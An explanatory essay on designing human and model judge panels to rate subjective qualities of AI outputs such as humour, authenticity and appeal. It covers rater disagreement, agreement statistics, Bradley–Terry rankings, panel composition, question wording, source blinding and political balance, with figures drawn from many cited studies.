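# Designing judge panels for subjective qualities of AI outputs: who rates, who abstains and what crowd votes can show

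## What a panel of judges measures when no answer is correct

A judge panel is a set of raters whom an evaluator deliberately chooses to say how good an AI system's outputs are. The raters can be people or language models acting as people. Evaluators use panels when they have no answer key. A developer can check a model's multiplication against the correct products, but has to ask somebody whether its jokes are funny, its imitation of a particular person is authentic, or its prose is appealing. Many developers ask a crowd instead of a panel. A crowd's verdict, like a panel's, depends on who the raters are. Crowd votes pool the judgments of a large number of raters, often volunteers, and there may be no record of who they were.

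### Why there is no answer key

In *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot*, Loakman, Maladry and Lin (2023) analyse a joke in which Donald Trump changes a lightbulb because somebody told him that Barack Obama had installed it. To find it funny, a listener has to know that Trump made a habit of reversing his predecessor's decisions and be willing to laugh at him. Someone who doesn't laugh because they lack the knowledge or the willingness has made no mistake. Professional judgement doesn't settle what is funny either. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), which tested models on The New Yorker's cartoon caption contest, cautioned that the editors' selections are not ground truth for funniness.

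The joke itself turns out to explain surprisingly little of its own score. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed the ratings that 11,067 people gave to a collection of 150 jokes. Differences between the jokes' average scores accounted for 8% of the variance, the usual statistical measure of spread. Roughly a third came from some raters being more generous than others across the board. The remaining 60% belonged to particular pairings of rater and joke, and mixes taste with noise. Five preregistered studies in *The Relative Importance of Joke and Audience Characteristics in Eliciting Amusement* point the same way: the listener explained more of the variance than the joke did, and the fit between the two explained the largest part. (To judge by its size, the biggest sample there is the same joke archive, so the two findings overlap.)

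The best figures on appeal come from ratings of pictures. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces. Private taste made up 75% of taste in the artworks and 40% in the faces. Some taste is shared, and *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* lists features that people like fairly reliably, such as symmetry. The split between private and shared taste may be different for prose.

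Authenticity differs slightly because the imitated person is or was real, and some facts about how they wrote are on record. But there is no record of how they would have answered a new question. A sister, a keen reader and a stranger will each compare the imitation with a different picture of the person.

### Four reasons why raters disagree

When two raters see the same two jokes and choose differently, one of them may have been careless, they may have interpreted an unclear question differently, the jokes may be so close in quality that the choice is arbitrary, or the raters may have different tastes. The data look the same in all four cases, but the evaluator should respond differently to each. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, draw similar distinctions from 132 publications and ten interviews. They add another cause, raters of the wrong kind,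 such as a language model answering a survey about human preferences. They also cite a study of managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, which would not have made an ambiguous task any clearer.

Asking the same person twice is a natural test for carelessness, because a careless rater contradicts herself while a rater with unusual taste repeats her answer. Few papers in computational linguistics do this; Harvey and colleagues report a count of 56 among more than 80,000. Psychologists do it more often. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, raters' judgements of how dominant a face looked correlated 0.62 with their own earlier judgements and only 0.37 with those of other raters, so a good part of the disagreement was stable. For judgements of a face's gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, which leaves little room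 for personal taste.

Humour is harder to test in this way. In *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques*, Rosenbusch and Visser (2023) invited 407 people to rate the same jokes again, mostly four to seven days later, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.49. People's moods change, and a joke may be less funny the second time, so inconsistent ratings don't necessarily mean that the rater was lazy.

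Unclear questions are easy to write. "Which joke is better?" could mean funnier, cleverer or safer to tell at work, and even "funnier" leaves open whether the rater should answer for herself or for most people. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, shows how much apparent disagreement can disappear on review. Its annotators gave identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed the mismatches, corrected errors and set aside cases where they had not really contradicted each other. Agreement rose to at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. Clarifying a question has limits, though. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that no set of instructions can define a subjective concept exhaustively and still capture the judgement people make in ordinary life.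 Raters given a twelve-point definition of "funny" will answer consistently, but they will be judging whether a joke fits the definition rather than whether it is funny in the ordinary sense.

When outputs are nearly equal in quality, raters only need a way to record that, usually the option to declare a tie. The disagreement that remains after all these checks comes from taste, which can be very stable. In one collection of artworks that Higashi analysed, raters' leanings towards abstract or figurative pictures on one half of the works correlated 0.96 with their leanings on the other half. Recruiting more raters averages out carelessness and random choices, but it does not remove these differences in taste.

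### Rating scales and pairwise comparisons

Evaluators collect judgements in two main ways. On a rating scale, the rater scores each output by itself. In *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), twenty raters scored cartoon captions from 1 (not funny) to 5 (very funny). In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs and says which is better on a named quality.

People use rating scales differently. In *Why do people laugh?*, Rosenbusch found that if one rater scored a joke 10, the chance that another random rater also gave that joke a 10 was 0.11, while the chance that the first rater gave a 10 to another random joke was 0.41. A top score was therefore better evidence about the rater than about the joke. Pairwise comparison removes this problem, since a generous rater is generous to both jokes. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, add that choosing between two jokes on the same prompt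 takes less mental effort than placing one on a scale. But a comparison doesn't show how good either joke is, since raters can prefer A to B and think both are dreadful.

A pile of pairwise results is not yet a ranking. The Bradley–Terry model turns it into one by giving every competitor a single strength score, chosen so that the scores fit the observed wins and losses as well as possible. If joke A has strength a and joke B has strength b, then

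P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

With a = 1 and b = 0, exp(a) is about 2.72 and exp(b) is 1, so A should win 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%, of its comparisons with B. Only the difference between the strengths matters, so strengths of 6 and 5 give the same 73%. Many leaderboards stretch the scale so that 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. On one of Ajayi and Mitra's leaderboards, where a language model did the judging, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73 points higher than the model Kimi K2, which implies that GPT-5's joke wins about 60% of the time. The basic model doesn't allow for ties, though extensions do. It also gives each joke a single strength for all raters, which treats raters as interchangeable.

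### Reading kappa and alpha

Two raters who choose between two jokes by tossing coins will agree half the time, so evaluators usually report agreement beyond chance. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, allows for missing answers, and on a numerical scale can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. For both, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Ajayi and Mitra had two language models judge the same 25,200 pairs of jokes. The models chose the same joke in 82.9% of pairs. With chance agreement at one half, that gives (0.829 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.658, which is the alpha the paper reports.

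People agree less, at least on hard pairs. Three human raters who compared 90 deliberately close pairs for Ajayi and Mitra reached an alpha of 0.416. That figure is not quite comparable with the 0.658, because it was calculated using the winning model's name as the label. This lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the same alpha corresponds to less raw agreement. *On the Wings of Imagination* reports a kappa of 0.49 for its captions, and *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.25 for general preferences. A common rule in the social sciences is to discard data with an alpha below 0.667, which would exclude all three sets. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) relays the objection that such fixed cut-offs are too rigid for subjective tasks. That seems right, since a low value can come from any of the four causes above.

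Alpha can be low even when raters' scores are close. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), raters scored the coherence of written justifications from 0 to 10. Their alpha was −0.043, although 92% of the paired scores lay within one point of each other. The justifications were all about equally good, so there was hardly any variation for alpha to pick up. High values also need careful interpretation. Harvey and colleagues point out that raters can agree because they share a misreading of the task. They can also agree because they are similar people.

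### Why composition is part of the measurement

Suppose that 70% of group X and 40% of group Y prefer joke A to joke B, and that everyone chooses. If X makes up a share x of the panel, A's expected support is

0.7x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.3x.

A wins if this exceeds 0.5, which happens only when x is greater than one third. On a panel with 20% from X, A gets 46% and loses. On an evenly split panel, it gets 55% and wins. A's Bradley–Terry lead over B rises from −0.16 to +0.20, although neither the jokes nor any rater's preferences have changed. Even ten thousand raters with the wrong mix would give a precise but biased estimate. Evaluators can reweight the groups afterwards, but only if they know which group each rater belonged to.

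Something like this happens with real raters. Among the 553 people in Higashi's main set of artwork ratings, 28% leaned the opposite way from the population on the main dimension of taste, abstract versus figurative. On a stricter test that combines all the dimensions, 9.6% ran against the population. Higashi also looked at 129 raters, mostly university students in Japan and China, who had rated 2,345 of the same artworks. Only 3.1% of them ran against the population on the stricter test. The pictures were the same, but culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale could each be responsible for the difference, and two samples can't separate them.

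Choosing the groups is harder than it looks from the algebra. In two studies with about 11,000 raters in total, Rosenbusch and Visser found that age, gender and broad personality traits added almost nothing to predictions of who would find a joke funny. A person's ratings of other jokes helped a good deal, as did knowing whether they understood the joke and whether they found it friendly or aggressive. A panel balanced by age and gender may therefore still be quite unbalanced in taste. But these results are averages over fairly general jokes, and they don't rule out a large gap between groups when the joke is about one of them.

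### Three purposes, three panels

The right value of x depends on why the evaluator is asking. A company that plans to offer a joke-writing assistant to a whole country wants to predict how the population will react, so its panel should resemble that population. If X is a fifth of the country, A should lose. The prediction covers only the average reaction. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* makes the same reservation about its own rankings, which don't show how any individual reader would react.

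An evaluator who wants to certify quality has a standard, such as whether a sketch is good enough to broadcast, and needs raters who know how to apply it. It doesn't matter what share of the population those raters make up. Low agreement is more worrying on such a panel than on one that mirrors the public, because people who share a standard should mostly reach the same verdict. The experts may pass a sketch that the public dislikes without either result being wrong.

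The third purpose is to find out whether some group is put off, and an average is the wrong statistic for this. When X makes up 80% of the panel, A wins with 64% of the vote even though 60% of Y prefer B. That preference doesn't show that anyone in Y was offended, since a person can prefer B and still enjoy A, so the evaluator has to ask about offence directly and report the answers by group. If the group makes up 5% of the population, a random panel of twenty will include none of its members about 36% of the time, so the panel should deliberately include more of them than their share of the population.

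### What studies have reported about their raters

Readers of published evaluations can seldom tell which of these panels was used. Loakman and colleagues searched the main computational linguistics venues from 2018 to 2023 for papers on generating humour, irony or sarcasm, and found 17 that used human evaluation. Only seven gave any demographic information about the raters. Four mentioned language proficiency, four location or nationality, and one education. None gave age, gender or social class.

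Even the papers that gave details often gave few. One paper said it had recruited everyone registered in a certain country on a crowdwork platform, but blanked out the country's name. Twelve of the 17 said how they found their raters, and all twelve used crowdsourcing, nine of them through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Nine reported inter-rater agreement and four described any training. The sample is small and ends in 2023, so it can't show what people do now. But for most of these papers, a reader who suspected that the result depended on the mix of raters could not have checked.

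Loakman and colleagues propose that every such study include an "evaluation statement". It would give the number of raters, how the evaluator recruited and paid them, and whether each rater saw every output. It would also describe the raters' age, gender, first language, cultural background (including political leaning) and expertise, the definitions and training they received, and how much they agreed. Loakman and colleagues accept a homogeneous panel when the work is meant for one audience. They also advise against collecting more detail than the description needs. A ten-year age bracket is usually enough instead of an exact age, and a nationality instead of a home town.

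## Wording the question and hiding the source

Changing the question can change a panel's verdict even when the raters stay the same. Volunteers for *CleanComedy* (2024), a dataset of friendly humour, rated "how funny a joke is" from 1 to 5, which could mean funny to them or funny to most people. Each joke's humour score is the mean of five volunteers' ratings, so it may combine answers to two different questions.

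### Your taste or other people's

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison of the two wordings. In the study, 630 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, rated about 1,000 AI-generated images. They rated how harmful or offensive they found each image, and how harmful or offensive other people would find it, both from 0 to 4. Men averaged 0.85 for themselves and 1.24 for others, while women averaged 1.08 and 1.33. If a developer treated any average above 1 as a warning, the men's ratings would trigger it only when the question was about other people.

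The groups also moved closer together when they answered for others. The gap between men and women shrank from 0.23 to 0.09, and the gap between Black and White raters from 0.43 to 0.20, possibly because everyone was picturing roughly the same public. (The scores may have risen partly because the question referred to "any other people", and raters can easily imagine somebody who would object to almost anything.) A designer who wants to know whether groups differ should therefore ask raters about their own reactions.

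When the aim is to predict how the public will respond, it is safer to ask a sample of the public what each of them finds funny and add up the answers than to ask them about others. People are not very good at predicting other people's reactions. *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that a recommender system predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than strangers, friends or family did. Guessing how supporters of the other political party would react is one case of this problem.

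A low score can mean that a joke failed or that the rater didn't think it was a joke. *A symbolic description of punning riddles and its computer implementation*, which tested an early riddle-writing program, put both judgments on one scale, where 0 was "Not a joke" and 1 was "A joke, but a pathetic one". *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017) separates them. Its raters first said whether a tweet was meant to be funny, and rated how funny they found it only if they said it was. This is useful because people agree more on whether a text is a joke than on how funny it is. In *ExPUNations* (2022), a dataset of puns, raters agreed moderately on the first question and less on the second.

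### Funny and offensive

Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Take it Personally*, analysed ratings of 10,000 short texts. Raters followed the same two steps, then judged offence in two ways. For general offence, they said whether the text targeted people simply for belonging to a group, or would offend a large number of people. For personal offence, they said whether it hurt them, for themselves or on someone else's behalf. The 1,821 raters were American native English speakers aged 18 to 70, and each text had about 20 ratings.

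Across 121,622 ratings, text rated as more offensive tended to be rated slightly less funny. Funniness had a correlation of −0.13 with general offence and −0.19 with personal offence. The two kinds of offence had a correlation of 0.60 with each other, so raters saw them as related but not identical.

Women gave lower humour ratings both to jokes that offended them personally and to jokes they thought would offend many people. Men's ratings fell with personal offence but had almost no relation to how many people they thought a joke would offend. The link between offence and funniness also grew stronger with age, and was strongest among raters aged 56 to 70. So asking raters only which joke is funnier will still partly measure offence, and how much depends on who is on the panel.

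Men and women differed little in their humour scores. Men gave the higher score in 53% of comparisons with women, where 50% would mean no difference, which fits Rosenbusch and Visser's finding that gender hardly helps to predict who will laugh. The gap was wider for personal offence, where men gave the higher score in only 41%. On individual jokes, either sex could be the more offended. A joke about blind children averaged 0.17 for general offence among men and 2.2 among women, while a joke set outside a gay bar averaged 2.4 among men and 0.85 among women.

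Two details of this questionnaire are best not copied. The general question combines whether a text targets a group with whether it offends many people, but a text can target a small group without offending many people. Raters who said a text wasn't meant to be funny also skipped the offence questions, so anyone too disgusted to call a text a joke never recorded that disgust.

### The halo effect

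Evaluators often ask readers for several ratings at once, such as creativity, quality and enjoyment. A reader who likes a poem may then give it high marks for everything without considering each rating separately, which psychologists call the halo effect.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments on creative writing. In one, described in the paper's *Online Appendix*, 1,342 people each read one of six ChatGPT poems and rated its creativity, its quality and their enjoyment of it from 1 to 7. The three ratings were closely correlated, at 0.76 to 0.80. The poem and the name of its supposed author together explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in each rating, so most of the correlation must have come from differences between readers, not from some poems being better in every way. Some of it may be halo, some may come from readers who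 give high numbers to everything, and some may be genuine, because a person can enjoy a poem for its creativity. These data can't separate the three.

Whatever the cause, three ratings like these are much less than three pieces of evidence. If the average correlation between them is r, the variance of their average is

(1 + 2r) / 3

times the variance of a single rating. With r = 0.785, that comes to 0.86, about the same as averaging 1.2 independent ratings.

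Readers can tell qualities apart when the difference is large enough. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with 1,383 people in which ChatGPT's fictional stories scored higher than its factual ones for creativity but lower for quality and enjoyment. The researchers asked the three questions in random order, which keeps the same question from always coming first and influencing the others but doesn't remove the halo effect. Giving each rater only one quality to judge reduces the effect more, but requires more raters.

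### When raters know or guess who wrote the text

Raters can also base their overall impression on something outside the text, such as the author's name. In *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, Bower and Steyvers (2021) showed 43 people 60 jokes from Reddit and 20 from GPT-2, an early language model. The raters scored each joke from 0 to 5 and guessed whether a person or an AI had written it. The human jokes averaged 3.16 when raters thought they were "definitely human" and 1.28 when raters thought they were "definitely AI".

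This pattern could reflect prejudice, but raters could also have guessed that a joke was an AI's because it was terrible, as most of GPT-2's jokes were. In a second experiment, Bower and Steyvers labelled every joke for 83 new raters. For each human joke, half the raters saw a false AI label. Human jokes averaged 2.83 with a human label and 2.77 with an AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant. This experiment is better evidence about the effect of knowing the source, because the experimenters controlled who saw which label.

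*Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor* (Joshi, 2025) did find that raters who knew the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the jokes scored them lower, at 2.93 out of 5, against 3.34 from raters who didn't know. But the study split 174 people into six groups, averaging 29 people each, and the reported test statistic fits a calculation that treats about 690 ratings per group as if each came from a different person. The two groups also gave the first seven jokes similar scores, 2.91 and 2.99, and most of the gap appeared later. If people simply disliked AI jokes, one would expect the gap to appear from the start.

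The evidence for stories and poems is much stronger. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* covers 27,491 participants recruited online between March 2023 and June 2024. Each read a text that was randomly labelled as written by a person or by an AI. According to *Lit bots beware*, an account from the University of Michigan, where Berg works, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. The penalty applied to good writing too. When 1,572 people read prize-winning stories by human authors, those who believed that an AI had written them rated their appeal 0.39 points lower. Readers who believed that a person had written them with AI's help marked them down by the same amount.

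One of the 16 experiments varied both the question and the label. Some of its 3,590 participants judged a story's artistry, and others judged its objective quality and coherence. The AI label lowered ratings about equally under both instructions, so careful wording does not remove the need to hide the source.

Labels can also make raters disagree more. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that revealing AI help often made people's ratings of the same text vary more. An evaluator who shows labels may therefore need more raters to get an equally precise average.

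*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used pairwise comparison instead of ratings. The study took 30 passages in English translation from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version in each of the 30 styles, and 556 people chose which of the two versions matched the style better. Without authorship labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. This fell to 47.8% with true labels and rose to 61.5% with the labels swapped. Thirteen language models given the same task showed a much larger shift, from 29.8% with true labels to 64.1% with swapped ones. Models acting as judges are also sensitive to presentation in other ways.

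The human label in that experiment named Queneau, so part of the 13.7-point swing among people may reflect respect for a famous writer rather than distrust of AI. Haverals and Martin got the same pattern with plainer labels, but they repeated the test only on the language models. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) used generic labels with people and found a larger swing. In one task, raters chose the more readable of two texts, a Wikipedia introduction and an AI's rewording of it. They chose the human text 48.8% of the time without labels, 64.8% with true labels and 31.6% with swapped labels.

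People may be harder to sway when there is a rule they can check. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke this rule nine times. Only 18% of people chose it when it was labeled as human-written, compared with 39% when it was labeled correctly. About thirty people saw each version, so this is only a hint.

Labeling an output as AI-generated doesn't always lower its ratings. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had participants evaluate answers to economic questions and found no systematic preference for the human ones. Answering economic questions differs from writing poetry, though, and anyone evaluating creative writing should expect a label to matter.

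### Telling raters how good the model is

If both outputs in a comparison come from AI systems, labeling them "AI-generated" may do little harm, because the label applies equally to each. Showing the models' names could bias the ratings more, because raters may have heard that one model is better.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, assigned each of 162 people to one of six GPT and Claude models. Each person first saw a page about the model, which was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. They then used the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

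Before using the model, people who had read the inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read the deflated one rated it at 4.79. Using the model for three tasks narrowed the gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work rose with the model's true capability, and the description had no detectable effect on that quality. The change in a person's opinion over the session had no detectable relation to the quality of their work (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on the two opinion scales), but it was related to whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50).

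GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. With such a noisy measure, the study could have missed a modest link between quality and opinion. Morabito and colleagues recommend that any evaluation based on users' judgement either hide the model's identity or measure what users expected. They also apply their finding to the votes behind public leaderboards, but the study supports this less directly. Its participants judged one named model after working with it, whereas a leaderboard voter may be comparing two outputs without knowing which models produced them.

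### Questions to use

For humour, a designer can first ask "Is this text meant to be funny, whether or not it works for you?" and then, for a pair of jokes, "Which of these did you find funnier? Answer for yourself, not for other people." Raters also need a way to say that they didn't get the joke. Every rater should answer two separate questions about offence: "Did this offend you?" and "Do you think it would offend many other people?"

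"Authentic" is a poor word to use in a question, because raters may take it to mean that a text resembles the person's writing, that it is sincere, or that the person really wrote it. If the aim is a good imitation, it is clearer to ask "Which of these replies sounds more like something she would write?" and then "How well do you know her writing?" An evaluator can ask "Which of these did she write?" only if one of them is real, and even then the answer measures whether raters can identify the real reply. They might do so by noticing one wrong date in an imitation that sounds like her throughout.

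To measure appeal, evaluators can ask "Which of these would you rather carry on reading?", a choice raters can imagine making. On the old riddle scale, the higher score of 3 also described something raters could imagine doing, "Might actually tell it to someone". "Which is better written?" is a question about craft, and a reader can admire a passage without wanting to read more. Evaluators can also offer raters a real choice. In one of their experiments, Raj and colleagues offered readers another text if they gave up a ten-cent bonus. The AI label had no significant effect on how many accepted, although this was a single experiment with 864 people.

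These proposed wordings are based on the studies above but have not been tested. A designer should try them on a few people first and ask each person what they thought the question meant.

### Whether to hide the source when judging authenticity

Blinding (hiding the source from raters) is easy to defend when the question is which joke is funnier, but harder to defend for authenticity, because authorship is part of what many people mean by the word. Suppose a man sends his aunt a letter of condolence that ChatGPT wrote. Even if it sounds exactly like him, she would have good reason to call it inauthentic if she found out. Her judgment would rest on relevant information about the letter, not on bias.

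Raters who know the source may stop judging the text, which is the argument for blinding. In an experiment by Raj and colleagues with 2,753 readers, an AI label lowered authenticity ratings of third-person stories by 0.44 points, about twice its effect on ratings of creativity, quality or enjoyment. Raj and colleagues think the loss of authenticity explains the other penalties, because the label had no significant effect on those ratings once the analysis controlled for authenticity. But the readers gave all their ratings after seeing the label, so a halo effect could produce the same pattern.

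Haverals and Martin's Cockney exercise shows how much a source label can change a judgement of authenticity. The human translation of Queneau's text spells out the accent phonetically, while GPT-4's version relies on slang. The language models chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time under true labels and 90% under swapped ones. In their written reasons, one model praised the translation's "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent" when it was labelled human, and another called it "caricatured" when it was labelled AI. People's choices shifted in the same direction, but by only 12 percentage points.

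A company that will have to label its product as AI-made also has a practical reason not to blind its raters, because it needs to know how customers respond to labelled text. Blinding also fails if raters can work out the source. Bower and Steyvers's raters guessed correctly for about 70% of the jokes, although the study used GPT-2, which made that easy. Zhu and colleagues' raters, who read text from newer models, did little better than chance.

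A designer can get both answers by splitting the raters. One group judges resemblance without labels, and another judges the same texts with true labels. The difference between their scores is the effect of knowing the source, and readers of the results can decide whether to call it bias or part of authenticity. The groups must contain different people because raters can't forget a label they have seen. The blind group should also guess the source, but only after finishing all the ratings, because the question makes them think about AI. If they give lower scores to the texts they attribute to an AI, that doesn't prove prejudice. They may have guessed AI because the text was bad, as with GPT-2's jokes.

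## Choosing raters by political leaning

A designer who recruits raters online without asking about their politics may get a panel that leans left. In *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk what social media companies should do about potentially misleading news articles. Of the 500 participants, 247 were liberals and 146 were conservatives. Such a group would probably like a joke at a Republican senator's expense more than the country as a whole would.

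### Party or position on a scale

A designer can ask raters which party they support or where they stand between left and right. Party and ideology usually match, but some Democrats are conservative, and some people with strong views support no party. Atreja and colleagues asked both questions, using seven-point scales from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They counted people as liberals only if they leaned both liberal and Democratic, and as conservatives only if they leaned both conservative and Republican. They counted the remaining 107 people as "others". The liberal and conservative groups are clear-cut, but the third group mixes centrists with people whose party and ideology don't match, so its average is hard to interpret.

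Asking raters which party they support is better when the material is about parties or politicians, because it shows whose side they are on. For a joke about taxes or gun control, their position on a left-right scale may be more useful. In *Whose truth is it anyway* (2025), van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues asked Dutch and American raters to place themselves between 0 (left) and 10 (right), then calculated how far each rater was from the party quoted in a text.

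A scale from liberal to conservative puts all political views on one line, so someone who wants higher taxes and less immigration still has to pick a single number. The end labels also don't fit everyone. Many American leftists see themselves as a separate group that opposes capitalism, rather than as very liberal, and the scale can't record that distinction.

The number of categories depends on the party system and the budget, since each category needs enough raters for its own average. Many American studies use three: Democrats, Republicans and Independents. Independents are not necessarily in the middle, because some vote for the same party every time but dislike its label.

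Asking about politics in a screening survey is safer than asking just before the ratings, because the question may remind people which side they are on. Atreja and colleagues asked it in a qualifying questionnaire, before anyone had rated an article.

### Equal shares or population shares

The designer then has to decide how many raters to take from each group. Matching each group's share of the population suits a panel meant to predict the public's reaction, while equal numbers suit one meant to compare the groups. A designer can also recruit equal groups and reweight their answers to match the population (post-stratification).

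Suppose that a party has the support of 20% of the population, that the designer can afford 200 raters, and that ratings vary equally within each group, with variance σ². If n₁ raters support the party and n₂ do not, the variance of the reweighted average is

0.2²σ²/n₁ + 0.8²σ²/n₂,

and the variance of the gap between the groups is

σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂.

With population shares (40 and 160 raters), the variance is 0.0050σ² for the whole-population estimate and 0.0313σ² for the gap between the groups. With equal shares (100 and 100), the variances are 0.0068σ² and 0.0200σ². The equal panel therefore measures the gap more precisely, but its whole-population estimate is only as precise as one from 147 raters recruited in proportion to the population.

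Reweighting requires population figures, and the American and British censuses don't ask which party people support. The designer therefore has to estimate each party's share from election results or surveys, and these shares change faster than a population's age or ethnic makeup. Reweighting also assumes that the Republicans on the panel resemble other Republicans, which may not be true of people who rate texts online for money.

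Collecting equal numbers of votes from each political group doesn't guarantee equal numbers of people. Atreja and colleagues collected 18 ratings of each article from liberals, 18 from conservatives and 18 from others. Fewer conservatives had signed up, so the median conservative rated 17 articles and the median liberal 11. One conservative's unusual opinions could therefore affect more of the results than one liberal's.

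### How much politics matters in ordinary conversations

HUMAINE, a large comparison of AI models, combines equal groups with reweighting. Its creators, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), work for Prolific, which sells access to online raters. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, they report recruiting 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. The participants came from 22 overlapping groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, three political groups in the US and supporters of five parties in the UK. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. A young Hispanic Democrat belonged to three groups and could take part once for each.

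Participants chose their own topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then said which model was better overall and on four narrower qualities, such as communication style. Petrova and colleagues analysed the answers with an extended Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and lets a model's strength depend on the rater:

strength for this rater = general strength + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3.

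Each adjustment shows how far a group departs from the average. Dividing the sum of three adjustments by √3 keeps it on the same scale as a single adjustment. Adding them assumes that being a Republican shifts a person's preferences by the same amount at 20 as at 70. To get a ranking for the whole population, Petrova and colleagues averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population.

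Model rankings varied more by age than by political leaning or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's model Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth.

Chance will account for some of these shifts, because the measure ignores whether a model moved up or down, so random movements add up instead of cancelling out. The figure for politics may be modest partly because the most common subjects were health, sport, technology, cooking and the creative arts, and a person's party has little bearing on how they judge a recipe. Petrova and colleagues didn't ask about humour, which they say might matter in some contexts.

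### How 1% can change a ranking

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a follow-up covering data up to June 2026, reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. That figure doesn't include politics, so it isn't evidence that party hardly matters.

Prolific measured "how people judge" partly by sorting votes according to how a rater's answers on the four narrower qualities fitted with their overall choice. In about 42% of votes, the rater favoured the same model on nearly everything. In 41%, the choice rested on some of the qualities while the others were tied, and in 17%, the rater chose a model despite preferring its rival on at least one quality. Raters tended to repeat their own pattern, 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, but the link between pattern and demographic group was very weak, at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 1%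 figure comes most directly from another measure, how much raters wrote in their optional comments.

Yet some rankings differed between countries. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's leading Qwen model ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific attributes this to small individual tendencies adding up over thousands of raters.

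A rater's group can explain very little of the variation in votes and still change which model wins, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of an equally large second group prefer model A to model B. Knowing a rater's group lets someone guess the rater's vote correctly 55% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. The variance between the groups is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the total variance of the votes is 0.25, so group membership explains 1% of it. Yet model A wins in one group and loses in the other. With 2,000 votes from each group, the standard error of each percentage is only about 1.1 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the middle of a crowded leaderboard, a few points can move a model up several places.

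Designers can therefore use a demographic panel to find out how groups differ on average, but they learn little from it about any one rater. Prolific is giving participants psychological questionnaires, hoping to explain what demographics can't. That may work, but the company also benefits commercially if evaluators value detailed knowledge of raters. Petrova and colleagues have published the dataset from the first study, so other researchers can check its group results.

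### Where Democrats and Republicans agree about slant

Party should matter more when the text is about politics. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 questions on political subjects such as the death penalty, school vouchers and transgender rights. They collected 180,126 assessments of the answers from 10,007 Americans, about 18 each. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), raters compared the answers head to head without knowing which models had written them. Dislike of Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, therefore could not lower Grok's ratings.

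*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in seven. Raters overall saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

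Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes how the researchers repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025. This time Grok was rated the most left-leaning. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and Independents did. Even Democrats saw it in three of the five models, but a panel of only Democrats would have missed it in the other two.

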